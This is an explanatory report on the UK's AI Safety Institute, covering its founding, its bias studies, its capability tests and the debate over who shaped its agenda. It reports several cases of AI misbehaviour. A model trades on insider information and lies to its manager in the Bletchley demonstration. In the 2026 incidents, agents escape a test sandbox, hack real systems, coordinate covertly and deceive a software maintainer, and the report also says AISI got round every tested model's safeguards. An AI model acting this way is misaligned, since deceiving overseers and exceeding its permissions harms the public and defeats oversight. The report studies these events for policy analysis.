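Total years of experience measure recruitment rather than results, and a few veterans can raise the total quickly. In February 2024 the institute had 23 researchers, not counting policy and administrative staff, while the renamed CDEI had about 33 full-time equivalent staff a month or two later. At that point the two bodies differed much more in money, skills and access to the Prime Minister than in size.

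Like the CDEI, the Taskforce relied on outside organisations for much of its early research. By the end of October it had 11 partners. Trail of Bits, a security company, studied cyberattacks, and ARC Evals, a non-profit later renamed METR, studied whether models could copy themselves and operate independently. The Center for AI Safety helped the Taskforce reach other scientists before the summit. Faculty, the company that had studied methods of reducing bias for the CDEI's review, now worked on ways to get round chatbot safeguards.

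On 30 October, in its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described persuading leading researchers to join the government as its hardest challenge. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote. Jade Leung, who left OpenAI that month, took a big pay cut, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*. To help with recruitment, the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, supplements technical staff's civil service pay with a "technical talent allowance". In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that staff below the senior leaders could earn at most £145,000 a year, and that many of the institute's staff had given up packages worth millions of dollars.

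Hogarth also tried to recruit at what he called "start-up speed". He invited applications through an online form and LinkedIn, took on the founders of one non-profit on secondment, and let his first research director, Yarin Gal, keep his post at Oxford.

These researchers needed computers powerful enough for large experiments. At first they depended on the data science team in Downing Street. The Taskforce then helped DSIT and the University of Bristol to set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips. When the government founded AISI in November, it promised the institute priority use of the £300 million national network that includes Isambard-AI.

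The researchers also needed access to the companies' models, but the Taskforce had little more power than the CDEI to obtain it. In September Hogarth wrote that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI "have already committed to giving us deep model access", though no law required them to keep this promise. Eight weeks later he wrote that his team was still working with the companies to secure that access.

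The promises had some effect. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before their developers released them. But Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that in May the institute would not say publicly which companies' models it had tested, and that the Ada Lovelace Institute had questioned the voluntary arrangement. Two years later, The Star reported that the institute's researchers still received no information about how companies train their leading models.

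### The summit at Bletchley Park

On 25 October the government published an analysis of frontier AI in preparation for the summit, drawing partly on previously classified information. According to Computer Weekly, the government said in the analysis that the technology could "threaten global stability and undermine our values". The next day Sunak announced in a speech to the Royal Society that the UK would create an AI Safety Institute, UKAuthority reported.

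The summit opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park. The Taskforce gave ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of control and unpredictable progress. Three months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described several of them.

For the demonstration on loss of control, the safety organisation Apollo Research had put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio. The researchers told the model that insider trading was illegal. They then pressured it with messages suggesting the company might go bankrupt, and had an invented colleague pass on a secret tip about a merger. The model acted on the tip 70% of the time. When its manager asked whether it had inside information, it often lied.

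As part of the work on misuse, government researchers gave a set of language models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Answering questions correctly is still far from making a weapon. The AI Safety Institute wanted the demonstrations to show politicians and others what current models could do and what later ones might do, and did not present them as "robust evaluations research". Apollo's result came from one invented situation, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a model would behave like this at a real firm.

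Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that powerful AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*). It also said that fairness and bias mitigation needed attention (*After the Summit*, 2023). But the summit was "predominantly focused on the risks posed by frontier AI", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement*. Participants in one roundtable, which covered crime, elections and global inequality, concluded that existing frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy" (UK government, *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries*, 2023). Their wording suggests that the language of existential risk had spread even to people discussing social harms.

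On the second day, the leading companies and a smaller group of countries discussed testing. Hogarth later wrote that nine companies had agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. The AI Safety Institute was more cautious, writing that countries and companies had "recognised the importance of collaborating" on such tests. The agreement gave the new institute work to do but no power to make companies cooperate.

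### AISI's founding mandate

Sunak launched AISI that afternoon, 2 November, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the risks it would examine from the start ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to people losing all control of AI, which ministers considered very unlikely.

The full mandate is in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which Donelan presented to Parliament. The institute's mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced systems, carry out basic research on safety, and share information with governments, companies, researchers and the public. Its tests would cover four areas:

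- misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons;
- effects on society, including loss of privacy, manipulation, damage to democracy, "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination";
- the strength of the safeguards that companies build into their systems;
- loss of control, including whether a system can deceive its operators or copy itself.

Donelan's department expected the institute's work on society to build on research by the CDEI, among others, although it had closed the CDEI's board eight weeks earlier. The department also suggested that the institute might develop ways to check training data for bias. Its definition of AI safety covered psychological, social and economic harm to individuals and groups as well as harm to whole nations.

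On paper, AISI could have done much of what the CDEI did, but only for some systems. It was to focus on the most advanced AI and consider single-task tools only if they had "high potential for harm". A model like the one in the benefits example might have met that test, but it would have been an odd choice for an institute whose purpose was to avoid being surprised by advances in frontier AI.

Under its mandate, AISI was not a regulator. It would not certify any system as safe and was not responsible for a company's decision to release a model. The government expected AISI's tests to provide an early warning that others would have to act on.

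AISI's promised funding for the rest of the decade depended on it showing that it still needed that much. DSIT kept the Taskforce's other jobs, which were finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capability (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). Ministers had announced the £100 million in April mainly for these purposes. By November the safety research had its own institute, with a chair and long-term funding, and the original programme had become part of the department's ordinary policy work.

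### What the institute did about bias

In October 2023 the Taskforce recruited Rumman Chowdhury, a former CDEI board member, to work on evaluating AI's effects on society. It also produced two studies of bias, which the AI Safety Institute published on 9 February 2024 in its write-up of the summit demonstrations.

The first study repeated an experiment from earlier in 2023, in which Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that image generators reproduce stereotypes. The institute gave the same prompts to a wider range of newer models and looked at the first 12 pictures from each. The pictures were better, but the stereotypes remained. In some cases, a request for "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

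The second study tested career advice because it could affect a person's later earnings. The researchers invented teenagers with various hobbies, school subjects and personalities, and had a language model act as each teenager's friend and recommend a career. They then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. One teenager liked French and history. If the parents were affluent, the model suggested a career as a diplomat in 93% of its answers and as a historian in only 4%. If they were less affluent, it suggested diplomat in 13% and historian in 74%. These figures are for one invented teenager, so they show that a large bias can occur but not how common it is.

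The CDEI's review had included nothing like this. AISI's researchers did not need records of real decisions, because they could make up as many fictional teenagers as they wanted and question the model about each one. Their method can reveal a model's tendencies, but not whether any real school, employer or benefits office is treating people unfairly.

By the time these results came out, the institute's social research was already moving away from bias. Four days earlier, Hogarth had announced that Chowdhury would not continue as a research director, partly to concentrate on other projects. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead the work on society instead. Hogarth said this work would study how AI affects the people who interact with it and what tasks they use it for, and did not mention bias. The institute said it would build on the bias studies with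 more realistic tests, "with a particular focus on assessing and quantifying psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs.

In May 2024 the institute published its first technical results from testing several publicly available models. The results covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomy, but not effects on society. That week Donelan announced up to £8.5 million in grants for outside researchers studying how to protect society from AI's risks, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*.

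The institute's social research has since dealt largely with influence. In 2025 it published a study showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the way users phrase a question affects how far a model tells them what they want to hear. Ministers had dropped bias from the institute's work when they renamed it in February 2025, as The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

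## The view that the technology changed

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced AISI's new name in February 2025. Ten days later he explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology. The institute would concentrate on serious risks to security, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In support, Kyle (2025) cited a "clear upward trend in AI system capabilities most relevant to national security" over the previous 18 months, but gave no figures.

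Kyle's sentence reflects a longer argument for having the institute. Most British regulators oversee a sector or an activity, such as energy supply, workplace safety or the handling of personal data. A general-purpose model fits none of these, and even its developer may not know how well it does a given task until somebody tests it. No regulator had the job of testing models, and DSIT had almost nobody who could. The companies had plenty of people who could, but they also had products to sell, so ministers who wanted an independent answer had to hire their own experts. The AI minister Kanishka Narayan gave much the same reason for AISI's creation in his written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (HCWS314, 2026), which said that AISI was there to understand the most advanced systems scientifically and give the government independent evidence to act on.

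The argument has to explain both the decision to spend the first £100 million in April 2023 and the later decision to keep funding the institute. The 18 months Kyle cited began in about August 2023, four months after the first decision, so the trend he described can only help explain the second.

### What anyone could know in spring 2023

Ministers committed the money before the government had tested anything. They could see what ChatGPT did and listen to the companies and researchers who worried about its successors. In March, ministers had described the most serious risks as unlikely.

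AISI has since tested models from that period, which gives an estimate of what a minister with a working laboratory would have seen. The results would not have persuaded anybody that a catastrophe was close. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, puts the limit of early 2023 models at hacking tasks that would take a human expert less than ten minutes, which they completed about half the time. The best of them succeeded less than 5% of the time on simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Models from 2022 did worse than biologists on biology questions.

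The case for acting in 2023 therefore rested on where the technology seemed to be going. That was a reasonable basis, because the government took about a year from the first funding announcement to publish any technical test results, and if ministers had waited for proof of danger before hiring testers, nobody in government could have supplied it. But they were still acting on an uncertain forecast. Technical change gave them a reason to test models, but it does not by itself explain why British ministers acted first. Every other government could see the same chatbots, yet Narayan told Parliament that AISI was the first body of its kind in the world. The April money was also mainly for adopting AI.

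### Comparing models with experts

The evidence for the second decision is much better, though for a long time few people outside government could check it. Until December 2025, AISI shared its results mostly within government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full report drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models.

AISI's simplest method is to give models and human experts the same questions. It wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on chemistry and one on biology, and put them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience. Even the experts scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI reports a model's score relative to theirs, so when it says the best models now beat biologists by up to 60%, it means a score of up to about 61%, which is 60% higher than 38%.

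The table gives some of the report's main results. The cyber and software figures are for tasks the models completed without human help.

| What AISI measured | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, relative to experts | 40% below (2022) | Up to 60% above (2025) |
| Cyber tasks suited to someone with under a year's experience | Under 9% completed (late 2023) | 50% completed (2025) |
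| Length of cyber task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% completed (late 2023) | Over 40% completed (mid-2025) |
| Simplified self-copying tasks | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% success (summer 2025) |

These results support Kyle's account. Within the 18 months he was describing, models overtook the biologists on AISI's questions in early 2024, overtook experts at working out why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong in mid-2024, and began to write workable instructions for experiments in late 2024.

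AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a difficult procedure with viruses, a task closer to making a weapon than showing more knowledge than a biologist. Some could use a frontier model and others only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high in the group with the model, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 8. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this would mean a success rate of about 54% in the model group. AISI had some AI-written instructions tried in a real laboratory to confirm that its scoring was meaningful.

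Carrying out instructions is harder than writing them, but AISI also reported that novices had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted it more did better. This may be because the most motivated or able novices consulted it more. In December 2025 the models still could not complete some multi-step design tasks from start to finish, and they failed at the later stages of copying themselves. AISI had not seen a model try to copy itself, or deliberately underperform in a test, unless a researcher told it to.

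### How long a task a model can finish

For hacking, AISI's main measure of progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete. It explained the method in May 2026 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The institute rates each of a set of self-contained hacking exercises by how long a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all of them and calculates the length of exercise the model can complete 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes of expert time, though the model itself may take more or less time. The institute caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, to keep results comparable over the years.

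In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. Narayan rounded this to five months for Parliament. A length of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes in a year if it doubled every eight months, and to 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. AISI fits the curve to past results and does not offer it as a forecast.

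Then two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored well above the faster trend. It is impossible to tell how far above, because they were near the limit of what the test could measure. The collection contains only six exercises of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the cap on tokens, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a task length.

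A rapid trend also helps AISI argue for its budget, so estimates from other groups are useful. METR, one of the Taskforce's early partners, has published results for software tasks that imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that another group, Lyptus Research, tested models against ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The agreement is reassuring, but the estimates are not fully independent, because AISI and Lyptus both use METR's method and so share its weaknesses. The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to whether a model can do it, since models fail at some tasks people do quickly and easily complete others people find hard. Still, the direction of the trend is clear even though the exact rate is uncertain, and AISI's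 estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any one model.

### Simulated networks

An exercise of this kind usually tests one skill, but an attack on a real company takes a long series of steps, and a mistake in any of them can end it. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without help. At the end of 2025, models still got stuck near the beginning of one range. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network. A later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

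Those networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them, the model started with access to the inside, and AISI had left a weak path for it to find. The institute spent five months on a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises organisations on computer security, reviewed the design. The aim, according to AISI's technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to see whether a model could find and exploit a way in that nobody had planted.

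On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten the network in every completed run. The figures in the table are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | | |
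| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to withstand the models for much longer.

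The test had several limits. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The head start probably makes the times and costs look more impressive than they should. The lack of defenders may matter more, because a competent security team would have plenty of time to notice an intruder who takes 15 hours. The 12 successes are good evidence about this one network, but they can't show how a model would do on another.

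The missing safeguards are a weaker objection than they first appear, because by December 2025 AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested. Some companies had made this much harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to get round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than 7 hours for a model released six months later. Well-known tricks still worked on other systems. If anyone can download a model, users can easily remove much of its protection. If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027.

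Evidence from outside the laboratory is less dramatic. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). However, the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and AI made them faster and more persistent rather than giving them abilities a typical attacker lacked. So far, the NCSC has described an increase in an existing problem, not the catastrophe for which ministers set up the institute.

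### The agent incidents of summer 2026

Until 2026 the case for worrying about loss of control rested largely on staged demonstrations, such as the one of an insider-trading model at Bletchley Park. When the Trends Report came out, the government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but this was no longer true seven months later.

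The incidents involved agents, which are AI models set up to pursue a task over many steps using software tools. In July several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan about the hack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan's statement to Parliament on 7 September covered incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported.

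In each case, Narayan said, people gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no supervision. The agents then did things their operators had not anticipated. Some got round technical controls, and one broke out of an isolated test environment. Some reached real systems they were not supposed to touch, and some tried to get real people to act for them. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through a channel nobody had intended them to have.

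AISI's own case began with a routine test in which seven models made 122 attempts to hack simulated networks. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped the test within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations 19 times, across 10 of the 122 attempts. In the most serious case an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

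Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and made 9 of the 10 attempts in which they occurred. It made 43 attempts in total, so it broke the rules in about one in five. This rate is high, but it does not measure how likely models are to misbehave in general. Most of the actions were part of a single line of activity, and some agents continued the work of earlier ones, so the attempts were not independent. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but in others the agent broke the rules even though the instructions were sound. AISI could not say for certain when the agent knew it was dealing with real people.

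These incidents support the view that the technology changed, because they are the best evidence yet that capable agents may pursue a goal by means nobody asked for, including deception. They happened in three organisations that knew more than almost anyone about the danger. But Narayan also told Parliament that established security measures and proper monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. On his account, the technology had become more dangerous and the people handling it had not kept up. AISI said that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It has since tightened that access and begun to introduce monitoring that can stop a test while it is running.

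AISI's purpose is to find dangerous behaviour before the public meets it. The test found such behaviour, but it also exposed members of the public to it. A state that tests dangerous models needs laboratories that can contain them, and Britain's could not fully do so in July 2026.

### Why rising capability does not explain less work on bias

Even if the dangers of frontier models justified a large new institute, they would not explain why ministers paid less attention to algorithmic bias. Public bodies were also using algorithms to make decisions about people, and the government wanted them to use more. More use of AI in public services means more occasions for bias, whatever happens at the frontier. Nobody has a reliable count of these tools over time, so it is hard to say how fast the problem grew, but there was no reason to think it was shrinking.

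Kyle told Onwurah that bias was a matter for others, and that his department was dealing with it through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funded ways of reducing bias and discrimination. This division of work is sound in principle. An institute of specialists in hacking and biology has no special advantage in checking a council's fraud model, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the ICO have legal powers that AISI lacks.

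The reply depends on those other bodies having the people and money to do the work, and Kyle was writing a month after DSIT had broken up the RTA Unit. The reply also works much better for a council's single-purpose model than for frontier models. The case for AISI is that nobody else in government could test general-purpose models, and this applies to their biases as much as to their knowledge of viruses. AISI had already shown that it could test for bias, in its work on career advice for invented teenagers. If a benefits office builds its checks on a frontier model, AISI is the part of government best equipped to test that model. Ministers may have had good reasons to keep AISI focused on security, but those reasons concern priorities, which a rise in capability does not settle.

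### What this view predicts

If AISI exists because of the technology, it should survive changes of government, even if ministers rename it or move it to another department. A new prime minister would inherit the same models and test results, and would need somebody to interpret them.

So far it has. Labour kept it after defeating the Conservatives in July 2024, and Burnham kept it two years later when he abolished the department it belonged to. His ministers give the same reason as Kyle. In October, Narayan argued in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that failures and misuse could become far more serious as models grew more powerful and autonomous. He was considering changing a cybersecurity bill to account for loss of control.

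This is a fairly easy test to pass, because models have improved under all three governments. Within months of taking office, a new minister who doubted the original case for AISI would have found new reasons to keep it. A long plateau in model capabilities would be a better test. In 2023 the government made the institute's future funding conditional on a continuing need for it, so if models stopped improving for several years and the known dangers came under control, ministers of any party should be willing to shrink it.

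## The view that a small network set the agenda

Britain acted before other governments that could see the same chatbots, so better models do not explain its timing. One possible explanation is that ministers listened to a fairly small number of company founders, investors and researchers who already feared catastrophe from AI. On this view, these people gained access to Downing Street in 2023, advised the Prime Minister and helped to run the body he created. Their fears became the government's priority, and algorithmic bias lost ground because few of them worked on it.

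Many of these people had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members give high priority to preventing human extinction. The movement's best-known funder, Open Philanthropy, has put $336 million into research on making AI systems do what people intend, according to *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025).

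### Who makes the argument

In 2023 Politico linked Sunak's turn towards AI safety to Silicon Valley and effective altruism. The Citizens, a journalism and campaigning group, cited that article in a report on the Taskforce that October. The group blamed "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy" for the summit's focus on distant dangers.

That phrase combines a claim about interests with a claim about beliefs. The first is that large AI companies gain when politicians worry about a future catastrophe, because it distracts them from the harm existing products do and may lead to rules that keep out smaller rivals. Loi and colleagues, who work for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, add that fear of extinction costs a company nothing in the short run, since its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. The second claim is that people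 who sincerely feared extinction got the jobs and chose the subject. Conflict-of-interest rules can do little about this, because they deal with interests such as shareholdings.

Academic work on the AI safety community mostly concerns its beliefs. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Ahmed and colleagues, describes how a scattered set of people became a field through careers advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to an abstract for a talk on the research, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), members now work across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which ensures that they keep a say in the debate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the same study and describes close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation, and a small group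 with outsized influence on policy. A government that hired one member would plausibly soon meet others. But Ahmed and colleagues studied the community itself, so their work can't establish who persuaded a British prime minister.

In the United States, the investor and White House adviser David Sacks has accused Open Philanthropy of buying a global scare campaign. According to Fortune (2025), he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap could have many causes, and the poll doesn't show that grants were one of them. The British evidence is more specific, though much of it needs the same caution.

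### Grants

The Citizens list grants to David Krueger, a researcher who worked with the Taskforce. He had received $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.09 million from three other funds linked to effective altruism. The grants show that the movement's funders had supported someone the Taskforce later chose, but not that they had any part in choosing him. These funders paid for much of the early research on catastrophic risk from AI, so a government recruiting in that field would have come across their grantees even without lobbying.

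Paul Christiano's case is closer to a conflict of interest. He sat on the Taskforce's advisory board and had founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team, ARC Evals, became one of the Taskforce's partners. The centre received extensive funding from bodies linked to effective altruism. Christiano had also worked for OpenAI until 2021. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when he was an OpenAI employee and a technical adviser to the funder. These facts show that the people and organisations were closely connected, but not whether the Taskforce picked ARC Evals because of Christiano or because hardly anyone else did that kind of testing.

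The Citizens' weakest example is Yoshua Bengio, another member of the advisory board. Google had given Mila, his research institute in Montreal, $10 million in three grants since 2016. But by 2023 Bengio was warning that systems like those Google was building might lead to human extinction. Google's money can explain that warning only if Google wanted him to give it.

### Shareholdings

Ian Hogarth had invested in AI companies before he became the Taskforce's chair. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four investments that fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three, and also in the AI company Faculty, which officials had not considered within scope. He sold them at their value in June 2023, when he took the job, so he could not profit from later events. He kept his shares in Stability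 AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from them.

Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a stake, and not to share what he learned in government with his outside interests. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural, but took no part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. In September 2023 he told a House of Lords committee that he had been "divesting a load of valuable positions", The Record reported.

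These were strict terms, and they rebut most of the claim about interests in his case. They don't address the claim about beliefs, since Hogarth had published his fears about "God-like AI" before his appointment. Ministers knew his views and may have chosen him for them. If so, his appointment suggests that something had already changed their minds.

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had a longer list of outside interests. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* names about 40 companies, most of them unconnected with frontier models. He had invested in Plural's fund and in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chairs. He also still held shares in Faculty when he took another government post in January 2025, and had to agree to sell them. Faculty had been a Taskforce partner since 2023, while Clifford sat on the advisory board. That might have been a reason to keep him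 away from Faculty's contracts, but it is poor evidence that ministers turned to catastrophic risk because of money, because Faculty had also worked on the CDEI's bias review and could sell its services to government under either agenda.

Clifford's investment company, Entrepreneur First, had raised money from two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, according to The Citizens. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. Hassabis, who heads a frontier developer, therefore helped to inform the Prime Minister about the dangers of frontier AI, and had a financial tie to Clifford, who helped to organise the summit on those dangers. Hassabis also spoke to Keir Starmer's cabinet in November 2024, so his access did not depend on Sunak.

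### Advisers and secondments

Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023 and 2024, is the most direct link between Sunak's office and today's institute. His official government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, credits him with leading the work that set up AISI and the Bletchley summit. In March 2026 he returned under Labour as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. According to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026), DSIT said the appointment had followed the recruitment rules but did not say whether it had advertised the job or considered anyone else. That August de Zoete became AISI's director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). By November he was leading the institute with a career civil servant, and both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors.

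His career fits the idea of a small network, but not the idea that effective altruists ran it. He had advised the Conservative education secretary Michael Gove and been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the EU. In both jobs he worked closely with Dominic Cummings, later Boris Johnson's chief adviser. He then started a company that saved households money on energy bills, and invested in more than 100 others. Clifford also came from start-ups, and had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk science that Cummings had championed. The network in Downing Street therefore looks at least as much like a group of politically connected entrepreneurs as a group of effective altruists.

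Jade Leung was OpenAI's governance lead before she joined the government in October 2023. Less than two years later, in August 2025, she became Starmer's adviser on AI, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to prime minister* (2025). Clifford, who had held a similar post, called her "a superb appointment". She joined after ministers had turned to frontier safety, so her career can help explain why the priority lasted but not how it began.

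Clifford's register mentions one secondment, in which a relative of his, a researcher at the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI, worked at DSIT. The secondment, which had ended by February 2025, shows one way outside researchers could work inside the department, but nothing in the register suggests that Clifford arranged it.

Loi and colleagues give a clearer American example. Open Philanthropy's fellowship scheme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. Even this placement proves only access to a politician, not that he did anything differently because of it.

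### Jobs at Anthropic

In 2025 Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted the jobs that former ministers took, set conditions in ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025). He may never use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving office, which means until July 2026, he also had to:

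- avoid lobbying the UK government for Anthropic or using his contacts to its advantage;
- give no advice on bids or contracts with the government;
- start no contact with the government on the company's behalf;
- limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics that did not conflict with his time as Prime Minister.

Sunak told ACOBA that Anthropic had approached him after he stepped down as Leader of the Opposition, and that he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had set up with his wife. He had met the company once while in office, at the round table of chief executives in May 2023, and may also have come across it at larger events. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. ACOBA accepted that some of his policies might have benefited companies like Anthropic, but concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward.

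The committee relied largely on what Sunak, the company and the Cabinet Office told it, so its conclusion is weaker than an investigation's would be. Even so, a job in 2025 could explain a policy from 2023 only if Sunak expected the job at the time, and there is no sign that he did.

A year later, on 2 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Clifford would run its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing ARIA, which had a commercial licence with Anthropic. The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that officials had known since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August. Onwurah had called the two roles "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter that the House of Commons published. On 6 September Clifford decided to resign from ARIA.

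The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper. The episode is better evidence about the safeguards against conflicts of interest than about what happened in 2023. Officials thought it was enough for Clifford to withdraw from certain decisions, and the arrangement ended less than a week after MPs heard of it. The article also lists politicians who went to technology companies, including George Osborne at OpenAI and Nick Clegg at Meta. Neither had any part in the turn to frontier safety, so former politicians can evidently find work in the industry without having promoted it.

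### The reply

Defenders of the government's choices say it had to recruit from the few places that had the expertise. In the summer of 2023 DSIT had one frontier AI researcher. Most of the others worked for the developers or for a few non-profits, many of which shared funders, and ruling out everyone with such connections would have left almost nobody to hire. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts the institute's success in attracting technical talent at lower pay among its main achievements.

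Clifford made the case for the summit to MPs a week after it ended, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected developers to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models they would release in 2024. Higher spending had so far produced more capable models, he said, but even their makers could not predict what those models would be able to do. He told MPs that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months when it had no serious competitor, and would be under pressure to test its next model faster. He also said private companies lacked the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst cyber and biological threats.

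An official with no interest in effective altruism could have accepted every step of this argument. Clifford also told the MPs that he regarded bias as a safety risk and that the summit had discussed it. His reasoning is a good case for testing models, but it gives little basis for deciding how much attention ministers should have taken away from other harms.

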